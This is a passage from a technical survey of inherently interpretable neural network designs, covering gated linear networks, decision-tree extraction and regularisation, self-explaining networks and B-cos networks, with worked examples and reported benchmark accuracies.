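One variant learns the matrices V_ℓ directly, without multiplying layers together. Another gives each path its own independently adjustable value, which takes m^L numbers and is practical only for small networks. In a third, the value network also receives x, so every open path contributes a linear function, and the boundary can also cut through the areas between the gating hyperplanes, as in a ReLU network. Lorik and colleagues found that on most datasets this third version was no more accurate than the one with constant values.

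### A small example, and whether the values matter

Banerjee and colleagues illustrate the DLGN with two inputs and two layers of two units. Its first-layer units, which we can call a and b, compute

a = −x1 − 2x2 + 2

b = x1 − x2 − 1

and the second-layer units compute

c = 2a + 1 = −2x1 − 4x2 + 5

d = 2a − 2b = −4x1 − 2x2 + 6

The path through a and c has value 16, a–d has value 0, b–c has value 2 and b–d has value 4. At two points, this gives:

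| Point | a | b | c | d | Open paths | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2 | −1 | 5 | 6 | a–c, a–d | 16 + 0 = 16 |
| (1.2, 0) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 1.2 | all four | 16 + 0 + 2 + 4 = 22 |

Between the two points only b changes sign, so the output jumps once, at x1 = 1. If we go straight up from (0, 0) instead, a switches off at x2 = 1 and the output falls to 0. At x2 = 1.25 we cross the line where c switches off, but the output stays at 0 because every path is already closed. So the output jumps only on gating lines, though not at every point on them.

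All the path values are zero or more, so we need a threshold to get two classes. We assign class 1 to outputs above 10. Whenever a is on, c is on too, and their path contributes 16. When a is off, the output is at most 2. The decision boundary is therefore the line x1 + 2x2 = 2, and the other three gating lines have no effect on the class.

Lakshminarayanan, Singh and Rajkumar (2022), in *Explicitising the Implicit Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks via Duality*, argue that only the gating network needs interpreting. They used a separate ReLU network to produce the gates for a value network. VGG-16's accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at about 93.5% when they fed the value network a constant input, and even when they applied the layers of gates in a shuffled order, compared with 93.6% for the ordinary network.

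This is a good reason not to look for pictures of objects in the value network's layers. But each shuffled network had its own trained weights, so the result shows that many value networks work equally well with the same gates, not that the boundary is independent of the values. In the small example, swapping the values of a–c and a–d leaves every gate unchanged, but class 1 then requires both a and d to be on, and the boundary turns a corner at (1⅓, ⅓). The boundary can only lie on the gates' hyperplanes, and the values determine which parts of them it uses.

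### Watching training move the hyperplanes

Each switching surface in a DLGN is a single hyperplane, so we can measure how far training moves it and what it moves towards. This is harder to do in an ordinary ReLU network.

Banerjee and colleagues did this with data whose true boundary they knew. They spread 30,000 points over a sphere in 100 dimensions and labelled them with an oblique decision tree, in which each test compares a weighted sum of all the inputs with a threshold. The tree had 15 tests, four of which applied to any given point. The hyperplanes defined by these tests were perpendicular to one another, and each leaf received the same number of points. They then trained a DLGN with four layers of 20 units on the labels and compared its 80 hyperplanes with the tree's 15.

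If v and z are vectors of length 1 perpendicular to two hyperplanes, the distance between the hyperplanes is

min(‖v − z‖, ‖v + z‖)

The distance is 0 for identical hyperplanes and √2, or about 1.41, for perpendicular ones. Before training, the gating hyperplane closest to each of the tree's hyperplanes was between 1.17 and 1.28 away, which is typical of random directions in 100 dimensions. After training, it was between 0.05 and 0.10 away, or at most about 6 degrees off. Thirteen of the 80 gating hyperplanes ended up within 0.3 of the tree's first question, its root. The two questions on the next level had three and five hyperplanes within that distance, and each of the other twelve had one or two.

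The root is a surprising favourite, because asking only that question doesn't help to predict the label. A simpler case shows why. Suppose points in a plane are positive if their two coordinates have the same sign, and negative otherwise. Half the points on either side of the line x1 = 0 are positive, so the line looks useless. Among the points with x2 > 0, however, it separates the classes perfectly. Banerjee and colleagues measure this with a coefficient for a region R and a dividing surface f(x) = 0:

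γ(R, f) = ½·| mean label where f > 0 − mean label where f < 0 |

Both means include only points in R, and the labels are +1 and −1. For the line x1 = 0, the coefficient is 0 over the whole plane and 1 over the upper half. The proposed explanation of depth is that gates in one layer can restrict the inputs on which another layer's gates matter. If a path is open only in the upper half, the training problem there is easy, and a hyperplane can move to solve it.

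They conjecture that a true hyperplane attracts gating hyperplanes in proportion to the size of the region where it separates the classes. That size should roughly halve with each level of the tree. From the root downwards, the average number of gating hyperplanes near each true hyperplane was 13, 4, 1.25 and 1.25. The root clearly had the most, but the counts don't clearly follow the conjectured proportion. Of the 80 gating hyperplanes, 44 weren't within 0.3 of any true hyperplane, although each could still form part of the boundary.

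Wider networks didn't find the tree more reliably. With 100 units per layer, 27 hyperplanes were near the root, but four of the 15 questions had none within 0.3. Banerjee and colleagues attribute this to gradient descent being greedy, since it fits many units to the same discontinuity and none to others.

Lorik and colleagues saw a similar imbalance. They trained a DLGN on points on a circle, where the target varied slowly along the top half and rapidly along the bottom half. After training, most of the last-layer gates were on in the top half, so more paths were open where the task was easy. They then altered the labels of clothing photographs to make half the classes much harder, and again more paths were open for the easy half.

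If moving the hyperplanes matters, networks that can't move them should do worse. Lorik and colleagues froze a DLGN's gates at their random starting positions. The network then needed more than 2,000 passes through the circle data to reach the error that the ordinary DLGN reached in about 200. Lakshminarayanan and Singh cite an earlier experiment on CIFAR-10 in which a network with fixed random gates reached 67.1% accuracy, compared with 79.7% for one with gates taken from a trained network.

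Gated linear networks, which Veness and colleagues proposed, also keep their half-spaces fixed. Each unit has several lists of weights and uses one of them depending on which side of certain random hyperplanes the input falls. Every unit predicts the label itself and learns from its own errors, so training needs no backpropagation. For a given input, we can look up which weights are in use. But when Banerjee and colleagues repeated the tree experiment with 20 inputs, a gated linear network reached only 66.8% accuracy, against 63.4% for a linear classifier and 96.1% for the DLGN. Its learning rule also differs from the DLGN's, so fixed half-spaces may not explain the whole gap.

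### Turning the hyperplanes into a tree

Since the largest cluster of hyperplanes forms around the root, one can try to recover the tree from trained networks. Banerjee and colleagues use the following procedure:

1. Train a DLGN on the data and multiply out its gating layers to get all m × L hyperplanes.
2. Group similar hyperplanes with a clustering algorithm. The centre of the largest cluster becomes the tree's first question.
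3. Split the data along that hyperplane and repeat the procedure on each half with a newly trained DLGN.
4. Stop when a part of the data is too small or contains only one class, and label that leaf with the majority class.

A tree with 15 questions requires training 15 networks, but most of them train on small parts of the data, so the total computation is roughly the depth of the tree times the computation for one network. Banerjee and colleagues tested the procedure on three synthetic datasets, each labelled by a tree of depth 4. The table gives the percentage of test points that each method classified correctly. A random forest combines many ordinary decision trees.

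| Number of inputs | DLGN | Extracted tree | ReLU network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 96.1 | 93.1 | 90.6 | 65.9 |
| 100 | 94.3 | 88.2 | 82.3 | 58.8 |
| 500 | 65.1 | 62.5 | 62.1 | 54.6 |

The extracted tree did better than the ReLU network on all three, and better than two methods that learn oblique trees directly, the better of which reached 84.9%, 64.7% and 61.3%. It used the copied hyperplanes without further adjustment. The tree would have failed if the clusters had formed for an unrelated reason, so its accuracy is strong evidence that Banerjee and colleagues interpreted them correctly, at least with 20 and 100 inputs. No method did well with 500 inputs.

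The tree is a new classifier that combines parts of several networks, not an exact description of the DLGN, and it scores between 2.6 and 6.1 percentage points lower than the DLGN. The test was also favourable, because a tree had produced the labels. Even then, following the tree for a point with 100 inputs means computing four weighted sums of 100 numbers each.

Banerjee and colleagues also compared DLGNs with other methods on 20 real tables, such as census and credit-card records, though they didn't report extracted trees for these. Averaging their results over the 20 tables gives 86.0% for the DLGN, 84.5% for ReLU networks and 86.3% for random forests. The DLGN beat the ReLU network on 18 tables, tied on one and lost on one. It beat random forests on nine, lost on eight and tied on three.

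Part of the DLGN's lead over ReLU networks may come from tuning, since its listed grid of settings has twelve times as many combinations as the grid for ReLU networks. Still, there is no sign that flat gates reduce accuracy on data like this. Gated linear networks averaged 82.5%, about one percentage point more than a linear classifier.

### Hyperplanes in pixel space

The DLGN is less accurate on photographs than ReLU networks of the same layout. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compared the two on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. In a DLGN for images, the gating network consists of linear convolutions with average pooling, so each gate still turns on in a half-space of pixel space.

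| Layout and data | ReLU network | DLGN | DLGN with max-pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.6 | 87.0 | 92.1 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 73.4 | 61.5 | 69.1 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 94.0 | 87.9 | 89.5 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 72.7 | 62.5 | 66.9 |

Lakshminarayanan and Singh described results like these as recovering more than 83.5% of a ReLU network's performance. This ratio understates the gap, since a DLGN with 61.5% accuracy recovers 83.8% of a ReLU network's 73.4% but gets about 12 more images in every hundred wrong. Lorik and colleagues found smaller gaps, with ResNet-110's accuracy falling from 94% to 89% on CIFAR-10 and from 73% to 67% on CIFAR-100. In a small five-layer network, the DLGN matched the ReLU version, with 73.2% against 72.2%.

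A deep linear network with the VGG layout reached only 37.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so adding gates with flat switching surfaces raised accuracy by about 49 points.

The last column of the table reports results with max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values. That value is positive if any one of them is, so a gate that depends on it no longer turns on in just one half-space. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues consider max-pooling a "benign" nonlinearity that can be studied separately from the linear part. But a linear network with max-pooling and no separate value network reached 88.3% on CIFAR-10, more than the DLGN with flat gates. Much of the accuracy in that column may therefore come from giving up the flat gates that made the network easy to describe.

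A hyperplane in pixel space may not mean anything to a person, but we can at least display it as a picture, as with first-layer weights. In a DLGN this works in every layer. The picture and its threshold together completely determine when the gate is on, which a feature visualisation does not do.

But using the picture to judge a close case is no easier than with any other linear classifier of images, and there are too many pictures to look at. VGG-16 applies the 64 filters in its first layer at 32 × 32 positions, so that layer alone has 65,536 gates. A single gate also cannot represent something like "contains a wheel", because no half-space of raw pixels can recognise a pattern in every position; that takes many gates and their values together. Even in a network with four layers of 20 units, 10,000 paths are open when half the gates in each layer are on.

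Lorik and colleagues drew the half-spaces only for two-dimensional data, where their effect is easy to see. On the census table, which has 14 columns, a hyperplane resembles a points system that adds points for age and working hours. The same architecture can therefore be readable on a table but not on photographs.

### Half-spaces without layers

Grover, Tapase and colleagues (2021), in *SPINE*, remove the layers altogether. The score of each class is

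max_i min_j (w_ij·x + b_ij)

The minimum is positive only where all of its linear pieces are positive, so its positive region is an intersection of half-spaces. The maximum is positive where any of the minimums is, so its positive region is a union of these intersections. For XOR, a single minimum is enough, because min(x1 + x2 − ½, 1½ − x1 − x2) is positive exactly between the two boundary lines.

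This formula trains badly, since pieces that are not currently the minimum or maximum get no gradient. Grover and colleagues therefore train a smooth version, whose parameter a controls how closely it follows the exact formula:

(1/a)·ln Σ_i [ 1 / Σ_j exp(−a(w_ij·x + b_ij)) ]

It reached 98% accuracy on MNIST and 89% on clothing images, the same as fully connected networks. The effects of its parameters are also easier to trace than in a layered network, because each piece influences the score mainly where it is selected.

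With several classes, though, the boundary between any two lies where their selected pieces tie, not on the individual pieces. The digit model has 64 pieces per class, so any two digits have 64 × 64 = 4,096 possible boundary hyperplanes between them.

The model's limited capacity becomes a problem on colour photographs. It reached 51% accuracy on CIFAR-10, slightly more than the 49% of a fully connected network with four hidden layers, but far less than a convolutional network. The simple formula is also less trustworthy here, because Grover and colleagues used 64 pieces per class with a ≤ 0.1. At a = 0.1, the smooth minimum can be as much as ln(64)/0.1, or about 42, below the true minimum. When they put the formula on top of convolutional layers, accuracy rose to 74%, but the half-spaces then divided a feature space instead of pixel space.

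### Training a network to resemble a small tree

The designs so far change the architecture. Tree regularisation leaves the architecture alone and changes what training rewards. Mike Wu and colleagues introduced it in *Beyond Sparsity* (2017) for networks that make predictions from a series of measurements over time. Training minimises

prediction error + λ·Ω(W)

where W is the list of all the network's weights and Ω(W) measures how long it takes a person to step through a decision tree that mimics the network. To find it, one runs the network on the training inputs and fits a decision tree to the network's predictions, ignoring the true labels. Then one counts the questions each input has to pass before it reaches a leaf and takes the average. If 70% of patients reach a leaf after one question and 30% after three, the average path length is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6. A larger λ favours networks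 that shorter trees can mimic.

Gradient descent can't use the average path length directly. A tiny change in the weights usually leaves every prediction the same, so the fitted tree doesn't change, and when a prediction does flip, the tree can change abruptly. The solution is to train a second, small network, called a surrogate, to estimate the average path length from the first network's weights. Its training examples are sets of weights collected while the first network trains, each paired with the average path length of the tree fitted to them. The surrogate is smooth, so its estimate has a gradient with respect to W. The estimate can be wrong, but one can check it by fitting a tree to the finished network.

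The trees are axis-aligned, meaning that each question compares a single input with a threshold, such as whether a patient's blood pressure is below some value. A doctor can answer that far more easily than a question about a weighted sum of 100 inputs. However, a small axis-aligned tree can only divide the space into a few boxes. A tree has to approximate a diagonal boundary such as x1 + x2 = 1 with a staircase, and every additional step lengthens some of its paths. The penalty therefore pushes the network away from diagonal boundaries, even where a diagonal would be correct.

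*Beyond Sparsity* tested the method on the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and of HIV. Wu and Parbhoo (2019) report in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* that on such medical tasks the resulting models are easier for people to simulate than models trained with L1 or L2 penalties, which favour zero or small weights, and predict just as well. This fits the earlier point that a network can have few non-zero weights and still need a large tree to describe it. Path length counts the steps a person would have to take, but it doesn't measure whether doctors who follow the tree can predict what the network will do.

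The tree also only approximates the network. The network still makes the predictions, and its boundary may differ from the tree's, perhaps for the unusual patients whose predictions a doctor would want explained. A hospital could use the tree instead, which would make the explanation exact, but the predictions would then have the tree's accuracy rather than the network's.

Wu and Parbhoo add a regional version for cases where no small tree fits the network well everywhere. People first divide the inputs into contexts that make sense to them, such as different hospital wards for patients. Training then favours a network that a separate small tree can mimic in each context. The network can behave very differently across contexts without needing one huge tree, so it loses less capacity. But a reader has to learn several trees, and someone has to choose contexts in which the network behaves simply.

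A tree can also approximate a network that wasn't trained to resemble one. *Understanding Deep Neural Networks from the Perspective of Piecewise Linear Property* (Hu, 2021) fits oblique trees, with a linear classifier in each leaf, to networks that are already trained. The network's weights don't change, but its training doesn't make it easy for a tree to match, so the tree may be large or inaccurate. OpenBox, which Hu's thesis also covers, matches the network exactly.

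### When the tree makes the prediction

A soft decision tree is a classifier in which each internal node sends an input right with probability σ(w·x + b) and left otherwise. Because these probabilities vary smoothly, gradient descent can train all the nodes at once. The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities along its path, and the prediction comes from the most probable leaf. In 2017, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton trained such trees on the outputs of an ordinary network. A tree trained this way approximates the original network, but if it replaces that network, it shows exactly how each prediction is made.

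Taking the more likely branch at each question doesn't always lead to the most probable leaf, which is the one the tree uses. Suppose the first question sends an input left with probability 0.6, and the next question on the left divides that probability evenly. Both left-hand leaves then have probability 0.3. If the next question on the right sends the input to one leaf with probability 0.9, that leaf has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The tree would use that leaf, but a person following the more likely branches would have gone left. The tree's decision boundary therefore doesn't have to follow its hyperplanes, unless the probabilities are all close to 0 or 1.

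A soft tree has no hidden layers, so each question uses the raw inputs directly, and all inputs that end at the same leaf get the same prediction. In the comparison by Banerjee and colleagues, soft trees averaged 83.9% on the 20 real tables, less than one point below ReLU networks. On the synthetic data with 20 inputs, they reached only 68.9%, against 90.6% for a ReLU network. An oblique tree of depth 4 had produced the labels, so the soft tree could have represented the right boundary, but training didn't find it.

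Neural-backed decision trees keep the hidden layers. An ordinary image network turns a photograph into a list of features z, and a tree replaces only the last layer, which would have computed a score w_k·z for each class k. The classes are the leaves of the tree, and similar classes sit close together. Each node has a vector, which for an inner node is the average of the class vectors below it. At each step, the tree moves to the child whose vector has the larger product with z. If the two children have vectors r₁ and r₂, the dividing surface is

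(r₁ − r₂)·z = 0

which is a hyperplane in feature space. Grover and colleagues describe the result as explaining the classification through a hierarchy of features and classes.

When the network takes one branch at each step, this tree itself makes the prediction. The network loses very little capacity, because the layers before the tree can be as deep and nonlinear as in any other network. It cannot correct a wrong branch taken early, though a version that multiplies probabilities, as a soft tree does, can avoid this problem.

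The network keeps its capacity in the layers that compute the features, which the tree doesn't explain. A hyperplane in feature space corresponds to a surface in pixel space that can curve as much as an ordinary network's boundary. Someone can therefore follow the tree from "animal" to "dog" without knowing which photographs the first step classifies as "animal".

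## Networks that act as a different linear model for each input

Some designs aim for what a neural-backed decision tree lacks, a readable formula that reaches all the way back to the input. A linear classifier has one, since each of its scores is a sum with one term per pixel. These designs keep the sum but let the weights change from one image to the next:

f(x) = W(x)x

The network computes a matrix W(x) from the input x, and its output is W(x)x. Row i of W(x) holds the weights for class i. Multiplying each weight by its input value gives that input's contribution, and the contributions add up exactly to the score for class i. A ReLU network without biases also has this form, with one W for each linear region.

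By itself the form guarantees nothing, because we can write any function this way. For a single score f, choose the weights

w(x) = f(x)·x / ‖x‖²

Then w(x)·x = f(x) for every x other than zero. Suppose f(x) = x1, so the score ignores x2. At (3, 4) the score is 3, and the weights are (0.36, 0.48). This attributes 1.08 of the score to x1 and 1.92 to x2. The explanation is wrong even though the contributions add up to the score, because x2 has no effect on it. An input-dependent linear model is therefore useful as an explanation only to the extent that its constraints rule out weights like these.

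### Self-explaining neural networks

David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola tried to prevent this with a penalty in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018). The score in their model is

f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + … + θ_k(x)h_k(x)

where h₁ to h_k are a few concepts and θ₁ to θ_k are their weights for this input. The concepts can simply be the raw inputs. For images, a part of the network learns them, and people see what a concept means by looking at the training images that activate it most.

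The stability penalty is meant to keep the weights nearly constant while the concepts change a little. It is the length of

∇f(x) − Σ_i θ_i(x)∇h_i(x)

The first term is the score's actual response to small changes in the input. The second is the response it would have if the weights stayed fixed. In the example above, with the raw inputs as concepts, the actual response at (3, 4) is (1, 0) and the weights are (0.36, 0.48). The difference is (0.64, −0.48), which has length 0.8, so training would push the model away from these weights.

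However, the penalty does not stop a ReLU network's weights from changing abruptly at the edge of a linear region. If the network has no biases, its penalty is zero inside every region, because its weights are constant there.

*Aligned explanations in neural networks* (Lobet and Chiaromonte, 2026) criticises self-explaining networks that learn their concepts. An ordinary network already combines learned features linearly in its last layer, with fixed weights, so it has one black box. A self-explaining network with learned concepts has two, one for the concepts and one for the weights. This objection is fair for images, but not when the model uses inputs such as age and blood pressure directly as its concepts.

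### The B-cos unit

B-cos networks change the basic unit of the network instead of using a separate part to choose the weights. *B-cos Networks* (Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, 2022) introduced them, and *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Singh and colleagues, 2023) extended them to more architectures.

An ordinary unit without a bias computes w·x = ‖w‖·‖x‖·c, where c is the cosine of the angle between w and x. The cosine is 1 if the two point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A B-cos unit fixes the length of w at 1 and raises the size of the cosine to a power B, keeping its sign:

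B-cos(x; w) = ‖x‖ · |c|^B · sgn(c) = (w·x) · |c|^{B−1}

The input x = (3, 4) has length 5. The weight vector (1, 0) has a cosine of 3/5 = 0.6 with x, so with B = 2 the output is 5 × 0.6² = 1.8. The weight vector (0.6, 0.8) points in the same direction as x, so its cosine is 1 and its output is 5.

| B | Output for w = (1, 0) | Output for w = (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 5 |
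| 3 | 1.08 | 5 |

A B-cos unit can output at most ‖x‖, and it reaches that limit only if w points in the same direction as x. The loss, binary cross-entropy, treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, so reducing the loss requires a high score for the correct class and not just a lead over the others. Unlike an ordinary unit, a B-cos unit can't raise its output by making its weights longer, so training turns w towards the inputs that should activate it. A larger B reduces the output more when w and x are poorly aligned.

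In a small experiment, Böhle and colleagues trained a single unit to separate a cluster of points from other points. They used the same cluster in two tasks but put the other points in different places. With B = 1, the best weights differed considerably between the tasks, because a linear classifier's weights determine the boundary, which depends on both classes. With a large B, the best weights were the same in both tasks and pointed at the cluster.

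This makes the weights easier to recognise, but it also means that they tell us less about the boundary. A linear classifier's weight vector is perpendicular to its boundary, whereas a well-aligned B-cos vector shows what one class looks like. To find the boundary, we have to compare two classes. In a single layer this is easy. The output rises with the cosine whatever B is, so classes i and j tie where their cosines are equal:

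(w_i − w_j)·x = 0

This boundary is a hyperplane for every B. Increasing B changes the weights that training finds, but the boundary can bend only if the network has at least two layers.

### Multiplying the layers into one matrix

The formula (w·x)·|c|^{B−1} is a weighted sum whose weights have been scaled by |c|^{B−1}. For x = (3, 4), B = 2 and w = (1, 0), the scaled weights are (0.6, 0), and multiplying them by x gives 1.8 again. Scaling every row of a layer's weight matrix in this way gives a matrix W̃_ℓ, which depends on that layer's input. The whole network then computes

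f(x) = W̃_L · … · W̃₂ · W̃₁ · x = W(x)x

The gates in a ReLU network also act as input-dependent factors, but each is either 0 or 1. Both products are exact. The B-cos factors vary smoothly, and with B above 1 they make the network nonlinear without ReLU.

The matrices of the two kinds of network look different. Training a ReLU network doesn't reward weights that resemble the image, and a row of its matrix, displayed as an image, usually looks close to noise. In a B-cos network, each layer's weights have to align with its inputs for the correct score to get large, so the row for "car" on a photograph of a car tends to look like the car. Böhle and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10 by combining B-cos units in pairs and passing on the larger output of each pair. With B = 1, such a network is piecewise linear, like a ReLU network. As they raised B to 2.5, the weights became visibly more like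 the objects. Accuracy rose from 93.5% at B = 1 to a peak of 93.8% at B = 1.25, then fell to 92.4% at B = 2.5.

So that the weights can be displayed in colour, the network receives each pixel as six numbers: r, g, b, 1 − r, 1 − g and 1 − b. With only the usual three, a black pixel would be (0, 0, 0) and could never contribute to a score. The pictures show only the pixels that contribute positively to the class, so they are not exact, even though W(x) is. They leave out the evidence against the class, which also affects which side of the boundary an image falls on.

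The most useful picture for understanding the boundary is the difference between two classes' contributions. This difference adds up to f_i(x) − f_j(x), so on the boundary the evidence for the two classes cancels exactly. Böhle and colleagues made such pictures for photographs on which the network was undecided. The pictures show which parts of each photograph favoured each of the two most likely classes.

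### Why there are no biases

With biases, the network computes W(x)x + b(x), so the contributions no longer add up to the score. Böhle and colleagues trained versions of a small ResNet with biases on CIFAR-10 and measured how much of the gap between the top two scores came from b(x). With two common types of normalisation layer, which rescale a layer's values to make training easier, the biases accounted for most of the gap. For those networks, an explanation based only on W(x) would leave out most of the reason an image was on one side of the boundary.

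They therefore removed every bias from the convolutional networks, including those in the normalisation layers. Attention, which transformers use to mix information from different patches, also fits the formula, because its output is a weighted sum of the patches with weights that depend on the image. But vision transformers also add a code for each patch's position, which acts like a bias. This makes the transformers' explanations incomplete, although Böhle and colleagues found that they still looked good.

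Some networks recreated a bias by adding a large positive contribution from the edges of the image to every class score, then used the object to lower the scores of the wrong classes. The explanations correctly highlighted the edges, which made them useless to a reader. The edges had little effect on the boundary, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change which is largest. When Böhle and colleagues subtracted the average score over all classes, the explanations showed the object again. They then changed the training targets so that training no longer rewarded strongly negative scores for the wrong classes, which fixed the problem.

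### Accuracy and localisation

On ImageNet, B-cos networks are almost as accurate as their conventional counterparts in some designs and much less accurate in others. Böhle and colleagues also tested whether the explanations highlight the correct part of an image. They arranged photographs of different classes in a 3 × 3 grid, or 2 × 2 for transformers, and measured how much of the positive evidence for each class lay in the correct photograph. Evidence spread evenly would score 11% on the larger grid and 25% on the smaller. The last column gives the scores of integrated gradients, a popular post-hoc method, on the conventional networks.

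| Network | Accuracy, B-cos | Accuracy, conventional | Localisation, B-cos | Localisation, conventional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9 | 76.1 | 90.2 | 26.9 |
| DenseNet-121 | 73.6 | 74.4 | 92.1 | 23.0 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 75.6 | 77.6 | 91.2 | 27.1 |
| ResNet-152, long training | 80.2 | 82.3 | 85.3 | 29.8 |
| ConvNeXt-Base, long training | 79.7 | 84.1 | 81.4 | 26.8 |
| ViT-Tiny (2 × 2 grid) | 60.0 | 70.3 | 69.8 | 39.8 |
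| ViT-Base (2 × 2 grid) | 74.4 | 75.3 | 74.6 | 42.1 |

The gap is largest for the smallest transformer and for ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design. Böhle and colleagues point out that the long training schedule was tuned for ConvNeXt, not for B-cos networks, which may explain part of the gap.

They also argue that the gap disappears if the conventional networks also have no biases. This comparison is less convincing because something probably went wrong in training the conventional ResNet-101 without biases. It reached only 70.1%, less than the smaller ResNet-50 (73.5%) and ResNet-34 (72.2%). In any case, someone choosing between a B-cos network and a conventional one can keep the conventional one's biases, so the comparison in the table is the one that matters in practice.

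The localisation results are strong, and part of the improvement comes from the network itself, since integrated gradients scored 57.5% on the B-cos ResNet-50, about twice its score on the conventional ResNet-50. But Böhle and colleagues built the grids from the photographs that the networks classified correctly and most confidently, which are the least informative about images near the decision boundary. The test also can't distinguish a network that recognises a dog by its ears from one that recognises it by its collar, because the ears and collar are in the same photograph.

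### Converting other models

All these B-cos networks were trained from scratch, which takes too much compute for the largest models. *B-cosification* (2024) converts a trained network by replacing its layers with B-cos versions, removing the biases and training it a little further. The converted image classifiers were often more accurate than B-cos networks trained from scratch, and needed a fraction of the compute. *B-cos LM* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2025) similarly converts language models while fine-tuning them for a task, and the contributions are then calculated for words instead of pixels.

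Graph neural networks classify things made of connected parts, such as molecules. Each atom is a node with a list of features, and every layer updates a node by combining its values with those of its neighbours. Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026) show in *B-cos GNNs* that the network's output can still be written as W(x)x if the network adds up the neighbours' values and uses B-cos units for everything else. Each prediction then splits exactly into contributions from the nodes.

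To test the explanations, they built molecules containing a benzene ring with two halogen atoms. The label depends on which halogen it is and where the two atoms sit on the ring, so eight atoms determine the class. They compared these eight with the eight atoms that contributed most. The score was the number of atoms in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The B-cos network scored 0.96, and integrated gradients on an ordinary network scored 0.83. The B-cos network's lead was larger on two other datasets with known answers.

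This is better evidence than a picture that merely looks right, because a label in these molecules can't be determined without the ring. But Groß and colleagues caution that the score measures agreement with the known answer, not with the network's computation. They describe the loss of accuracy as moderate. On two collections of real molecules, the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, fell from 0.80 to 0.72 and from 0.79 to 0.73. In one of these collections, a B-cos network with B = 1 did much worse, at about 0.58, because its node updates were linear. B therefore controls the network's non-linear capacity as well as the alignment.

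The same algebra can show which words of a prompt affected the image made by a text-to-image diffusion model, even though such models have no classes or decision boundary. Bernold, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) built a diffusion model of this kind in *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks*. When it failed to draw a shark requested in the prompt, the word "shark" had a relevance of only 0.18%. These explanations are incomplete because the model also receives a noisy image and the number of the current step, which both act as biases. The model's images were also worse than those of an ordinary diffusion model.

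### The grid on the chest X-rays

*Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (Arya, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2025) reports a different problem. A regular grid covered the explanations for chest X-rays and made them unusable for a radiologist. The grid came from the layers that shrink the image by keeping only every second position. Detail that is too fine for the remaining positions to represent turns into a false, coarser pattern, an effect known as aliasing. This pattern changes both the weighted sums and the cosines of later units, so it ends up in W(x).

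The grid was therefore a true part of the explanation, and removing it from the picture afterwards would have made the explanation less faithful. Arya and colleagues instead changed the network to remove the finest detail before dropping any positions, either by blurring or by cutting off the highest frequencies, and the grid disappeared.

On a pneumonia dataset, the conventional ConvNeXt-Base had an accuracy of 81.0% and the two repaired B-cos versions had about 79%. Recall, the share of pneumonia cases that a network finds, was 45% for the conventional network and about 80% for the repaired ones. Higher recall with lower accuracy means many more false alarms, and lowering the conventional network's threshold could have a similar effect. But the repaired networks' AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, was also higher, at 88% compared with 82%, so they ranked the patients better.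 The original B-cos network already had a recall of about 80%, so the repair didn't cause the increase.

Removing the grid made the explanations cleaner but not precise. Only about a fifth of the positive evidence lay inside the boxes that mark the disease, which cover about 12% of the image. If W(x) is exact, the network really does draw on much of the X-ray outside the boxes. A radiologist might read this as a bad explanation, but it would be useful to know before trusting the network.

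### An accurate network with a meaningless explanation

Lobet and Chiaromonte object that in a B-cos network the weights meet the pixels in the first layer, and the formula W(x)x appears only once someone has multiplied the layers together. In their own design, PiNets, the last step of the computation is the explanation:

f(x) = a + b·Σ_d π_d(x)·z_d

Here z_d is a feature that people can interpret, such as the brightness of pixel d, and π_d(x) is its coefficient. An encoder extracts information from the image, and a decoder turns it into one coefficient per pixel. The network then multiplies each pixel by its coefficient and adds up the results, so a reader can see the exact weight each pixel has in the final sum.

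One test of PiNets used small images of squares, circles and triangles, and the task was to detect whether an image contained a triangle. In one version, the decoder was a simple layer that ignored where things were in the image. This network classified the images very accurately, but its coefficients located the triangles barely better than chance. The encoder had evidently computed the answer already, so the decoder could reach the right total with almost any pattern of coefficients. The network had learned a version of the uninformative formula w(x) = f(x)·x/‖x‖².

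With a decoder that builds up the map of coefficients region by region, the same kind of network highlighted the triangles. Supplying the correct maps for 25 training images, about 3% of the total, made its maps nearly perfect. The networks with good and bad explanations both ended in the same sum, so the difference came from the decoder. Another version added up the coefficients without multiplying them by the pixels and gave very similar results, so even the linear formula over pixels contributed little to the quality of the explanations.

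This weakens Lobet and Chiaromonte's criticism of B-cos networks. Putting the explanation in the last step doesn't ensure that a pixel's coefficient is related to that pixel. In a B-cos network, a pixel's weight is at least computed by multiplying the weights through which the pixel acted on the score. Lobet and Chiaromonte also argue that, with a good decoder, a network can't be accurate unless its explanations are meaningful. The shapes support this only for a task in which a few connected pixels contain the whole answer.

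A second, more realistic experiment trained a PiNet on satellite images labelled only with the number of pixels under water, not their locations. The overlap between its coefficients and hand-drawn maps of the water scored 0.256, where 1 is a perfect match. A network trained on the maps scored 0.332. A target that depends on area evidently moves the coefficients towards the right places, but most classification tasks don't have such a target.

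### One explanation is not the boundary

The main objection to all these designs is that W(x) explains only a single prediction. A linear classifier's one set of weights describes its whole boundary, but an input-dependent model has different weights for the next image, and we can't infer them from the first set.

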